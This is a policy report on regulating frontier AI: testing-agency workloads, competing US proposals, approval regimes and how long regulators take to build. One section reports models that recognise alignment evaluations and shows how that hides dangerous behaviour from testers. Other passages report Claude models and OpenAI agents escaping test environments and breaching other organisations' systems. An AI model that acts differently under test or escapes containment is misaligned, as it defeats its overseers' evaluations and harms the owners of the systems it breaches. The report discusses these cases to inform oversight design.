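A simple calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how a growing number of developers affects a testing agency. Suppose the agency has 30 technical staff who each work 44 weeks a year, or 1,320 staff-weeks in total. A full evaluation takes ten people six weeks, or 60 staff-weeks, and each developer releases four models a year.

workload = (new models per year × staff-weeks per model) / available staff-weeks

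With five developers and 20 models a year, the workload is (20 × 60)/1,320, or 91% of the staff's time. Twenty is a little above Kumar and Manning's median forecast of the yearly number of models close in size to the largest training run. With fifty developers and 200 models a year, the workload is (200 × 60)/1,320, or 909% of the staff's time, and the agency would need about 273 testers to keep up.

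Even at 91%, long waits are likely because developers don't space their releases evenly. If the staff form three teams of ten and models arrive at random times, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about nine weeks before a team is free. The test would then take another six weeks.

The agency can reduce the load in three obvious ways. It can spend two staff-weeks screening each model and fully evaluate only the riskiest fifth. It can share tests and results with other governments, which might cut a full evaluation from 60 staff-weeks to 35. It can also accredit private testers to do 25 of the 40 full evaluations. It would then spend seven staff-weeks rechecking each of those 25 and 100 staff-weeks a year inspecting the testers.

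| Arrangement | Calculation | Staff-weeks | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five developers, full evaluation of every model | 20 × 60 | 1,200 | 91% |
| Fifty developers, full evaluation of every model | 200 × 60 | 12,000 | 909% |
| Fifty, with sorting by risk | 200 × 2 + 40 × 60 | 2,800 | 212% |
| Fifty, with sorting and shared tests | 200 × 2 + 40 × 35 | 1,800 | 136% |
| Fifty, with sorting, shared tests and private testers | 200 × 2 + 15 × 35 + 25 × 7 + 100 | 1,200 | 91% |

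Sorting reduces the workload by far the most, but it depends on a good quick screen. If half the models needed a full evaluation, sorting alone would leave the workload at 485%. The screen would also miss some dangerous models. If ten of the 200 are dangerous and the screen has a 90% chance of catching each one, it would miss one a year on average, and the chance of missing at least one would be 65%. A single missed model may cause serious harm if the developer publishes its weights.

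If regulators chose which models to test by training compute alone, they would miss a start-up that fine-tunes another developer's model. It might be better to consider what the original model could do and how much the new developer changed it. OpenAI proposes clear thresholds for when a new version of a model needs another evaluation, which would save work on minor updates.

AISI and CAISI have already shared work by testing Kimi K3 together. But a widely shared test is more likely to end up in a model's training data, so the agency would have to keep some tests to itself and replace the others regularly.

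Accreditation shifts evaluation work from the agency to private firms. In the example, these firms would spend 875 staff-weeks a year on evaluations and would need the same scarce specialists as the agency. They would also need secure computers. Mascellino reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Anthropic has far more money for containment than a small testing firm would. An accreditation scheme should therefore cover a firm's security as well as its competence.

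Khan suggests that with only about five leading laboratories, a government agency could test models itself faster and more independently than a new private industry could. The example supports this for five developers, but it doesn't show that an agency could do the same for fifty.

### What the American proposals would require

The main American proposals differ on who tests a model and who can stop its release:

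| Proposal | Who tests or audits | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2026 | CAISI before release; private assessors certified by CAISI at intervals | Only the developer |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Independent evaluators under a rating and assignment system | The government |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Evaluators who register but need no licence | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |

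Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release, once it had the staff and skills to do so. It could recommend changes but not block a release. If it missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI could keep up. In the illustrative agency, a model would take about 15 weeks on average from submission to result, even with only five developers. With a 60-day deadline, many models could therefore be released before the agency had finished evaluating them.

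In June, Anthropic asked for a stronger power. Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed treating frontier models like cars, aeroplanes or drugs. A model that failed to meet high safety standards should have its release "blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The Decoder reports that Anthropic's accompanying framework would make developers hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. Its rating and assignment system was meant to prevent "evaluator shopping", where a company picks the most lenient evaluator.

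The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published on October 16, was weaker on both points. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours.

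Commerce could then ask a federal court to block the model, but only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The requirement that the risk be imminent is poorly suited to models whose weights are published. Such a model might help someone make a virus a year later, and Commerce would struggle to show in advance who would do it or when.

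Critics compared the bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July with support from both parties. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that evaluators under Anthropic's bill could certify themselves and that Commerce could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects auditors in that position to compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. More developers would make this problem worse, because the agency would have less time to recheck each result and would depend more on the evaluators' honesty.

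The court procedure drew as much criticism. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that the bill doesn't tell the court to weigh the harm of not blocking it. The bill would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks.

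There is a reasonable case for involving a court. In June the government forced Anthropic to cut off two models and, as the Cato Institute notes, gave no public explanation. A company treated this way has good reason to want a judge to check the evidence. But a court can act quickly only if the agency has its evidence ready, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights little more than a week after putting the model on sale. A better compromise would let the agency impose a short delay on its own and require a judge's approval to extend it.

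Anthropic defended the draft, saying it contains "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Anthropic also promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws. Hashim says the bill has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and AI that automates AI research.

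In November, Amodei outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds better AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. Under this plan, the government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that federal law should mostly set a minimum that states may exceed, and that a developer that obeys the law should remain liable for harm caused by its carelessness. This is a change from the October bill, which would have replaced state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports.

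A speed limit of this kind could work for a few companies that regulators know well. It would be hard to enforce on fifty, because somebody would have to know when each company finished a model and what its staff then used it for.

### Approval before training or release

Supporters of approval often point to medicines and aircraft. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for an approval regime, begins with a liquid medicine that an American company sold in 1937. The company had checked the medicine's flavour, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous. The medicine contained a chemical found in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The following year, Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe, but gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to refuse one. Congress extended the limit to 180 days in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster.

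The proposed approval process for AI mostly follows the one that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses for new types of aircraft:

1. A developer that plans to train a model above a compute threshold applies for permission. It describes the model, the timetable, the abilities it expects at each stage and its security measures.
2. While the regulator monitors the training, the two sides agree on the requirements for release and on an experiment to test each one.
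3. The developer carries out the experiments after training, and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator states how the developer may deploy it and which safety measures must continue.

The main advantage of requiring approval is that the developer has to provide the evidence. Without this requirement, a government that suspects a model is dangerous has to prove it, usually with less information than the company has. Starting the review before training also lets the regulator check security in time to prevent a theft.

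*Certified Safe* cites the FAA's record as a reason for optimism, with only two deaths in American commercial aviation from 2010 to 2024. That count leaves out the 346 people who died abroad in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA had approved the plane after leaving much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. An AI regulator that lacked expertise would also be tempted to let developers check their own models.

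The design also assumes that there will be few models, because developing dangerous abilities takes large investments. This was a fair assumption in 2024, but as more developers reach a given ability, the regulator has to process more applications and can spend less time on each.

Approval also requires a list of tests that a safe model would pass and a dangerous one would fail, which nobody has yet. The Center for Democracy and Technology calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what testers want to know.

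### Models that recognise tests

An AI model might behave better if it suspects it is being tested. In December 2026, AISI reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends, for example by staying within the limits of its task. Anthropic has said that the model's suspicions make its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

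Suppose a model would do something dangerous in 1% of real cases, but always behaves well when it suspects a test, and it suspects one in 96% of trials. Testers would see the dangerous behaviour in only 0.04% of trials. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, they would need about 7,500 trials, compared with about 300 if the model never suspected a test. This is a worst case, since a model that suspects a test doesn't necessarily act differently.

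The problem weakens evidence that a model is safe more than evidence that it is dangerous. A model that breaks into a well-protected network is able to do so, whether or not it thought it was being tested, but a model that fails may lack the ability or may have held back. Evaluations are therefore more useful for warning defenders than for supporting an approval, which usually depends on the absence of bad results.

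Embedded evaluators could help by comparing a model's test results with records of its ordinary work for company staff, where it has less reason to suspect a test. Outside testers can make their tests more realistic, but that takes time and makes the tests harder to share. The more standard a test becomes, the easier it may be for a model to recognise.

### Small developers and incumbents

Approval costs a small company about as much as a large one. At $5,000 per staff-week, a developer that had to pay for the 60-staff-week evaluation in the example would spend $300,000 per model. Testing four models a year would cost 3% of annual revenue for a start-up that earns $40 million and 0.24% for a company that earns $500 million. Delay could hurt the start-up more than the cost of testing. A 15-week wait is almost as long as the shortest measured lag of open-weight models behind closed ones in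 hacking, so the start-up's product might be out of date before it went on sale.

OpenAI says its plan should protect start-ups. Khan replies that the plan merely asserts this, and that audits and evaluations would act as a "tollbooth" for any start-up that reached the frontier. Exempting small companies would spare them this burden but leave their models unchecked. The government could instead pay for the evaluations, or count earlier tests of the original model towards the approval of a fine-tuned version.

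Large companies also have more opportunity to shape the rules. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop some of its measurement methods with frontier developers, who have models and technical knowledge that the government lacks. Khan warns that a body that keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party it deals with. The resulting tests might suit the way large companies already work and be awkward for other developers. Publishing draft standards and inviting comments from small developers and outside researchers would make such a bias easier to spot, though it would also slow revision.

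Some opponents object to approval requirements on principle. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz quotes Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, who called an earlier bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". The objection is probably weaker for closed models than for published weights, because a developer that sells access to a service isn't publishing anything for others to study.

### Developers who never apply

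An approval regime works on companies that have something to lose if they ignore it. A foreign laboratory with no American business has little to lose, and an anonymous group has even less. *Certified Safe* also raises the risk that a company trains a model legally and then uses it internally without permission. It recommends better tracking of compute and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

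OpenAI proposes that federal agencies stop using models that have not undergone a recognised safety evaluation, and stop buying products that rely on them for sensitive work. This would give foreign developers that want government customers a reason to submit their models for evaluation.

A testing agency can still evaluate the weights of a model that nobody submitted. AISI published its results for Kimi K3.1 Pro 34 days after Moonshot released the weights. That was too late to affect the release, but defenders learned what attackers could now do. AISI could have informed them sooner by starting work when the model first went on sale in October and publishing early results.

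An agency therefore needs to reserve some staff for models that arrive without an application. Ten such models a year, at 35 staff-weeks each, would raise the workload in the last row of the earlier table from 91% to 117%. Without more staff, the agency could examine them only by examining fewer models from developers who cooperate.

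## How long it takes to build a regulator

A government has to create, fund and staff an agency before it can test fifty developers' models or hold up a dangerous release. Lead time is the time from deciding to create a regulatory function to the day it works. LawAI (2026), which wants governments to prepare early, assumes that building enough institutional capacity for the most powerful AI will take years. Recent experience partly supports this. Germany had a small team working on advanced models within two months of deciding to set one up, but the European Union took more than five years to get from the first draft of its AI Act to the power to fine the developer of such a model.

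### What has to happen, and in what order

Building a regulator usually starts with passing a law, and regulators don't control how long that takes. The EU's AI Act took more than three years from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force in August 2024. Lawmakers added most of the rules on general-purpose models while the bill was under discussion, which was quicker than starting a new bill. California's governor vetoed a bill on frontier models in September 2024 and signed a milder one a year later.

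A law may also need amending after it passes. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, approved the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. In her memorandum, she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, so companies waited three months after the law was first signed for its final text.

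An agency may then have to write detailed rules. A US federal agency often needs a year or more to take public comments and explain its rules in writing. A legislature can avoid much of this by putting the main duties in the law itself. California did so, and according to the law firm Alston & Bird, its law took effect on January 1, 2026, three months after the governor signed it. Most of the work fell on the companies. The state assigned enforcement to its attorney general and incident reports to its emergency services office, both of which already existed.

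Hiring can be slow even for a small office, because AI companies want the same people and pay them more. Testers also need computers that a model can't break out of. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and compromised Hugging Face's systems. LawAI lists AISI among the organisations that announced serious containment failures that summer. AISI had several years' experience, so a new agency should not expect to have safe facilities within weeks.

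Standards define what counts as adequate compliance by developers. Independent experts spent about nine months drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and finished in July 2025, three weeks before developers' duties began. Technical standards for other parts of the AI Act missed their deadline that year, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that depended on them.

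Finally, opponents may go to court. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 announced an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that conflict with federal policy (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). A court case may cause no delay if the agency can keep working while judges consider it, but if a judge suspends the law, the delay could last a year or more.

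Once a law has passed, officials can write rules, hire staff and set standards at the same time, but they need at least some of the staff before they can build tests. Leaving out court cases, the lead time is roughly:

lead time = law + max(rules, hiring + tests, standards)

Suppose the law takes 9 months, rules 12, hiring 6, tests and secure facilities 9, and standards 10. Doing these jobs one after another would take 46 months. If rules and standards are written while the regulator hires staff and then builds tests and facilities, the work takes 15 months after the law passes, or 24 months in total. An existing agency could start hiring, building tests and drafting standards while the legislature is still debating. The tests would then be ready in month 15, but the rules would not be ready until month 21. If the law itself contained the main duties, the whole system could work from month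 15.

The durations are illustrative, but the order in which they matter is realistic. Extra money for hiring doesn't help an agency start sooner if it is still waiting for rules, and passing a law quickly achieves little if nobody can carry out the tests it requires.

### How long the first tests took

Britain and the United States set up their testing institutes by executive decision rather than by legislation. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models, and that November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI). The institute had begun testing by February 2024 and published its first results, on five models, in May, 13 months after the funding was announced.

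The AI Security Institute now has over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and describes itself as a unit inside government that can operate like a start-up. It has £66 million a year and priority access to computing power, and it pays more than the rest of the civil service, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026).

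CAISI, which took its present name in June 2025, had less money than Britain's AISI. The US government announced it in November 2023, and Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024, about an eighth of what Britain now spends on AISI. CAISI signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and published its first test of a new model, jointly with AISI, that November. It took about as long as AISI to produce a first result.

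Germany started its AI security institute with people it already employed. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) says that AI security gained wider attention there during a public debate about whether attackers could use Claude Mythos against the country's financial system. On June 8, 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the National Security Council decided to create the institute. By early August, a "nucleus" of staff from the federal cybersecurity office and the Federal Network Agency was at work, and the government formally announced the institute on August 31.

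The nucleus was therefore working about three months before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it is far from a full institute. The announcement gave no staff or budget figures, and the ministries had not answered a question about them, according to the German company Fame Systems. Pralle and colleagues report proposals of €60 million to €75 million a year. They also point out that Germany had endorsed an international plan for such institutes in May 2024, more than two years before the decision that quickly produced the nucleus.

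Governments could set up these three institutes quickly partly because none of them can order a company to do anything. A body that only tests models and gives advice needs no new legal powers or appeals procedure.

### How long the first enforceable orders took

The European Commission set up its AI Office in early 2024, before the AI Act was in force, and pays for it from its own budget. By 2025 the office had more than 125 staff, though many work on research and industrial policy rather than on the most capable models. Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, two years after the Act entered into force. The year in between gave the Commission and developers time to prepare, but compliance during that time depended on developers' willingness.

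New York has moved faster, with a much smaller office. On January 13, 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* reported the governor's plan for an Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) inside the state's Department of Financial Services. The amended RAISE Act lets the office write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office must also set up two reporting channels, including one for critical safety incidents, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

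Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, on September 21, nine months after approving the law. Gilman is a technology lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company. Registration opened on November 10, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later, the attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the law, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. Enforcement starts on January 1, 2027, giving Gilman just over three months to prepare.

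That may be long enough to receive forms from a few large companies, but it's a short time to learn to judge whether a risk assessment is any good. The office may soon have more to do. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that a second version of the law would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors and might limit the computing power companies use. Its supporters proposed these powers before the first version took effect.

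Even a well-funded regulator that inherits powers and staff can take two years to issue its first enforcement order. President Obama signed the law creating the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau on July 21, 2010. The bureau opened exactly a year later with powers taken from seven existing agencies and several hundred staff, many of whom came from those agencies. It gets its money from the Federal Reserve, so it didn't have to wait for Congress to approve a budget. It issued its first enforcement order in July 2012, when Capital One agreed to refund $140 million to customers and pay the bureau a $25 million penalty.

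Some of the bureau's powers took longer. It began supervising nonbank lenders only in January 2012, when it got its first permanent director. Its main rule on whether borrowers could afford their mortgages took effect in January 2014. The bureau kept working through two Supreme Court cases, which struck down its director's protection from dismissal in 2020 and upheld its funding in 2024. But in February 2025, a new acting head told staff to stop nearly all their work, which shows that a government can remove regulatory capacity within days even if it took years to build.

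| Body | Start of the count | First test or service | Earliest enforceable order |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Funding announced, April 2023 | First published tests, 13 months | No such power |
| US institute, now CAISI | Institute announced, November 2023 | First published test of a new model, 12 months | No such power |
| German institute | Decision to create it, June 2026 | Nucleus at work, 2 months | No such power |
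| EU AI Office | AI Act in force, August 2024 | Code of practice, 11 months | 24 months |
| New York's DIGIT | Law approved, December 2025 | Registration, 11 months | 12 months |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Law signed, July 2010 | Opening, 12 months | 24 months |

A government that already has money and some suitable staff can probably publish useful tests about a year after deciding to. It should allow one to two years after a law passes before the regulator can issue its first order. New York's 12 months is the time until it may first impose a penalty, and investigating a company and winning a contested case could take much longer.

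### Lead time measured in lags

In hacking, open-weight models have recently matched closed ones after 4 to 7 months. Dividing a function's lead time by these figures gives the number of times open-weight models could catch up while a government builds it. Illinois's governor signed its law in July 2026 and independent audits begin in 2028, about 17 months later:

17 / 7 = 2.4 lags, and 17 / 4 = 4.3 lags

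A government would also need a head start equal to the lead time minus the lag to have the function ready when the open-weight model comes out. The months in the table are counted from the signing of a law (in the European case, its entry into force) or the announcement of an institute.

| Function | Lead time in months | Number of lags | Head start needed before the closed model's release |
|---|---|---|---|
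| Independent audits in Illinois | 17 | 2.4–4.3 | 10–13 months |
| Incident reports in New York | 12 | 1.7–3.0 | 5–8 months |
| Fines for developers in the EU | 24 | 3.4–6.0 | 17–20 months |
| First published tests in Britain | 13 | 1.9–3.3 | 6–9 months |
| Published safety plans in California | 3 | 0.4–0.8 | None |

Claude Mythos Preview came out in April 2026, and people could download a model with similar hacking ability in November. To have audits like those in Illinois in place by November, a state would have had to sign its law in about June 2025, ten months before Anthropic announced Mythos. Few legislators were thinking about such a model then, though they could have anticipated it with a good forecast.

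The comparison assumes that a government decides to act on the day the closed model appears. Most would take longer, and the figures leave out the time spent passing a law. Europe's power to fine took 63 months from the first draft of the AI Act, which is 9 to 16 times the lag of 4 to 7 months in hacking. The comparison also assumes that this lag will hold and that it applies to other dangers, although nobody has measured it well in biology.

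A regulatory function may do little good on its first day. The first Illinois audits will take time to finish, and Illinois can't easily audit a company in Beijing. Incident reports won't let New York recall a model's weights after they are published. Delay matters most for functions that have to act before a model is published, such as testing it or ordering its developer to wait. An incident-reporting system that starts six months late misses some early warnings but can still collect later ones.

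The figures may also overstate how slow governments are. The lag starts again with each new capability, but a government has to build most of a regulator only once. Illinois's auditors will arrive too late for models of the Mythos Preview generation, but they could be ready for the models that leading companies release in 2028. Their tests will need updating, but that should take less time than creating the audits from nothing.

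Even if people can soon download a highly capable model, companies with a few million dollars might still wait one to four years before they could train one themselves. A regulator that takes two years to build would then be too late to influence the first open release, but it could still be ready in time to supervise many of those new developers.

### Hiring faster and borrowing staff

The US government takes about 100 days on average to fill a post. In a severe shortage, an agency can get permission for direct hiring, which lets it skip the usual ranking of candidates. It can also borrow staff from universities, state governments and some non-profit organisations for up to two years, usually with the option of two more. Experts from AI companies can't be borrowed this way, but they can serve as temporary government employees for up to 130 days a year. A 2025 LawAI report covers how to bring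 technical experts into government during an AI-related national security crisis, which has to be planned before the crisis begins.

Even with faster paperwork, a regulator has to offer salaries that candidates will accept. Pralle and colleagues cite an industry report that pay for AI safety specialists has risen 45% since 2023. German law generally forbids federally funded bodies from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees earn. Pralle and colleagues suggest setting up the new institute as a company owned by the federal government, like the country's agency for disruptive innovation. That agency can decide for itself to pay more when there is a compelling reason, and it can carry over 30% of its yearly federal funding to later years.

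But the innovation agency has these freedoms because of a special law passed in 2023, and the new institute would probably need one too. Faster hiring would then have to wait for legislation, the slowest part of the process. Britain avoided this problem by placing its institute within an existing department and letting it offer higher pay.

Borrowed staff bring secure offices and a working knowledge of government, which explains much of Germany's speed. They may also bring a conflict, because both of the agencies behind the German nucleus have enforcement powers. Pralle and colleagues warn that a company might withhold an unreleased model if it feared that the Federal Network Agency would use what it learned to ask the European Commission to act. They suggest that the institute share only general findings with the two agencies, and nothing that identifies a developer. That would protect voluntary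 access, but officials who found a serious problem in one company's model couldn't tell the colleagues with the power to deal with it.

Using an existing agency's legal powers can save more time than borrowing its staff. New York's attorney general was advertising a portal for whistleblowers at AI companies in mid-September 2026, more than three months before the RAISE Act took effect. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would spare each state the cost of building a secure system, and no state would have to pass a law first. But an existing agency may be poorly suited to the new work. A financial regulator knows how to read a company's filings and protect its confidential information, but it has no particular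 reason to employ anyone who can tell whether a model could help make a virus.

Contracted testers are another quick source of expertise. A government could hire a firm that already has tests and secure computers, and have it examine published weights straight away. For a closed model, the firm would need the developer's consent or a law that requires access. If several governments hired the same few firms at once, some would have to wait. The agency needs at least a few experts of its own to write the contracts and notice poor work.

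AI may speed up some of this work. LawAI expects it to make compliance much cheaper by drafting reports and running standard tests, and a regulator could use similar tools to read what companies send in. These tools would do little to speed up the steps that depend on elections, court timetables or a job candidate's notice period.

### Slowing development

Governments could also gain time if companies developed new models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued that companies should slow the growth of AI's abilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Amodei's company, Anthropic, acted on this by delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment.

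StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as calling the six-week pause "very substantial". Amodei says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks may therefore be a large part of one company's lead.

Postponing the training run makes much less difference to when dangerous abilities arrive. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit group that models AI progress, estimated a median delay of 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continued, so the postponed run can use whatever its researchers learn in the meantime.

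A regulator could do almost nothing with two or three days, which is under 1% of the 17 months before Illinois's first audits. Giving regulators time wasn't the delay's main purpose, though, and six weeks may be quite useful to a company that already has a security team and a list of weaknesses to fix.

A wait that repeats with each new model has a larger effect. Amodei has proposed waiting 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. The estimates below come from the AI Futures Project's modelling. Lifland reports those for the first two milestones, and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gives those for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

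| Wait after each new frontier model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

A 60-day wait can delay superintelligence by more than 60 days because it applies again to each new model. Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is limited because researchers keep using the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse. In estimating the delay, Lifland generously assumes that a 60–90-day rule starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements. All the estimates depend on assumptions about how much AI speeds up research, and the underlying ranges are wide.

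On these figures, even the longer wait would give governments only a few months. That would cover much of the lead time New York needed for its incident reports, but less than half of what Illinois needed for its audits. Amodei had suggested in September that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals would not provide that much time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticises the 14-day wait more harshly, comparing it to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving near a cliff in thick fog.

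A slowdown by the leaders delays the first closed model with a new ability, but it does not directly stop followers from matching models that already exist. If American companies with a six-month lead lost six weeks and their Chinese competitors lost none, the lead would fall to about four and a half months. Defenders would have less time between the first closed model with an ability and the first open-weight one. The lead would shrink less if followers learn from the leaders' models and so have to wait for them too.

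The AI Futures Project therefore wants international agreement. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible while trying to negotiate. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. That delay would be long enough to build any of the regulators described here. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits.

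Governments can slow some of the inputs without an agreement. In July 2026, Hochul ordered a one-year halt to building large data centres in New York, according to Spangler. A year is about as long as the state needed to prepare its new office. But companies can build in other states, and the order doesn't affect data centres already running.

Slowing the whole frontier would also take time to prepare. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies state that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to do it deliberately, and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Enforcing a slower pace would require inspectors, secure access and international negotiators. Many of the inspectors would have to come from the small pool of specialists that the testing agencies are trying to hire.

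## Whether to create powers before the need is proven

A government that waits for clear proof of danger may need one to two years after passing a law before its regulator can issue a first order. In hacking, open-weight models have recently caught up with closed ones within four to seven months. These figures are a reason to start early, but a government that does so may prepare for the wrong danger, or use new powers simply because it has them.

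*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes that governments start early by spending heavily on the ability to regulate, while putting off most of the regulation itself. Christoph Winter directs the Institute for Law & AI, a research group where Charlie Bullock is a senior research fellow.

### Four assumptions and the measures that follow

Their argument, published in April 2026, starts from four assumptions:

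1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years. By this they mean AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what good or harm they will cause, or how best to govern them.
3. A technology that matters this much to both civilian life and national security will inevitably need some government oversight.
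4. Building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so governments can't wait until the systems exist.

Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare for many possible futures. Their approach is "radical" because they would spend an almost unlimited amount of money, effort and political capital on anything that improves a government's options without holding back innovation.

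| Area | What they recommend |
|---|---|
| Information from companies | Public disclosure of what isn't sensitive, confidential reports to a federal agency, and audits once these are working |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees who report a serious danger, even if nobody has broken a law |
| Sharing information | Secure channels between agencies and with allied governments; antitrust guidance so that companies can share safety findings |
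| Rules and definitions | Rules that apply only under stated conditions; definitions that an agency can update |
| Evaluations | A permanent CAISI with more money and a wider mandate; subsidies for independent testers |
| Security | Detailed voluntary standards for AI companies, which the government could make a condition of grants and contracts |
| Hiring | Higher pay, faster recruitment and a reserve of outside experts for emergencies |
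| State laws | No broad federal ban on state AI laws before a federal framework exists |

Licences for training or releasing models are not on the list. Winter and Bullock also deliberately left out any expansion of emergency powers.

### Between precaution and the market

Suppose a company finds that its new model is unexpectedly good at hacking. Under what libertarian writers call permissionless innovation, the government would enforce existing laws, encourage voluntary standards and otherwise let the company decide whether to release the model. Under a strict precautionary principle, the company couldn't release the model until it had proved the model safe. Under Winter and Bullock's strategy, an agency would already receive reports from the company and employ people who could check them, so it could advise on whether the danger justified a new rule.

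Winter and Bullock have some sympathy with the market approach. They think excessive regulation of nuclear power led to hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution, because people burned other fuels instead. But hardly anyone would let private individuals buy nuclear weapons, and Winter and Bullock expect that transformative AI might matter as much militarily.

Winter and Bullock reject strict precaution because it ignores the harm that regulation can do, but they accept milder versions that weigh that harm against the harm of not regulating. Some scholars argue that a small chance of human extinction outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, and that research would continue in authoritarian states if democracies stopped it.

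They are also sceptical of writing detailed rules based on forecasts of the technology. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping, and the personal computer soon made most of it obsolete. Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, discuss a related danger that Europe may adopt strict rules without the expertise to enforce them.

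The strategy is least clear about when to stop preparing and start regulating. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) says he can't promise that everyone will agree on when regulation has become a national security imperative. One reader commented that deciding when to regulate is the harder problem. In the hacking example, an agency could have excellent evidence and still not know how strong the evidence had to be before the government should act.

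### How well the assumptions hold

Winter and Bullock don't defend the first assumption. In a later article, Bullock asks readers to accept only that transformative AI might arrive within about 15 years. The spread of capable models would be a reason to prepare even if transformative AI never arrived, since people can already download a model that can break into simulated company networks.

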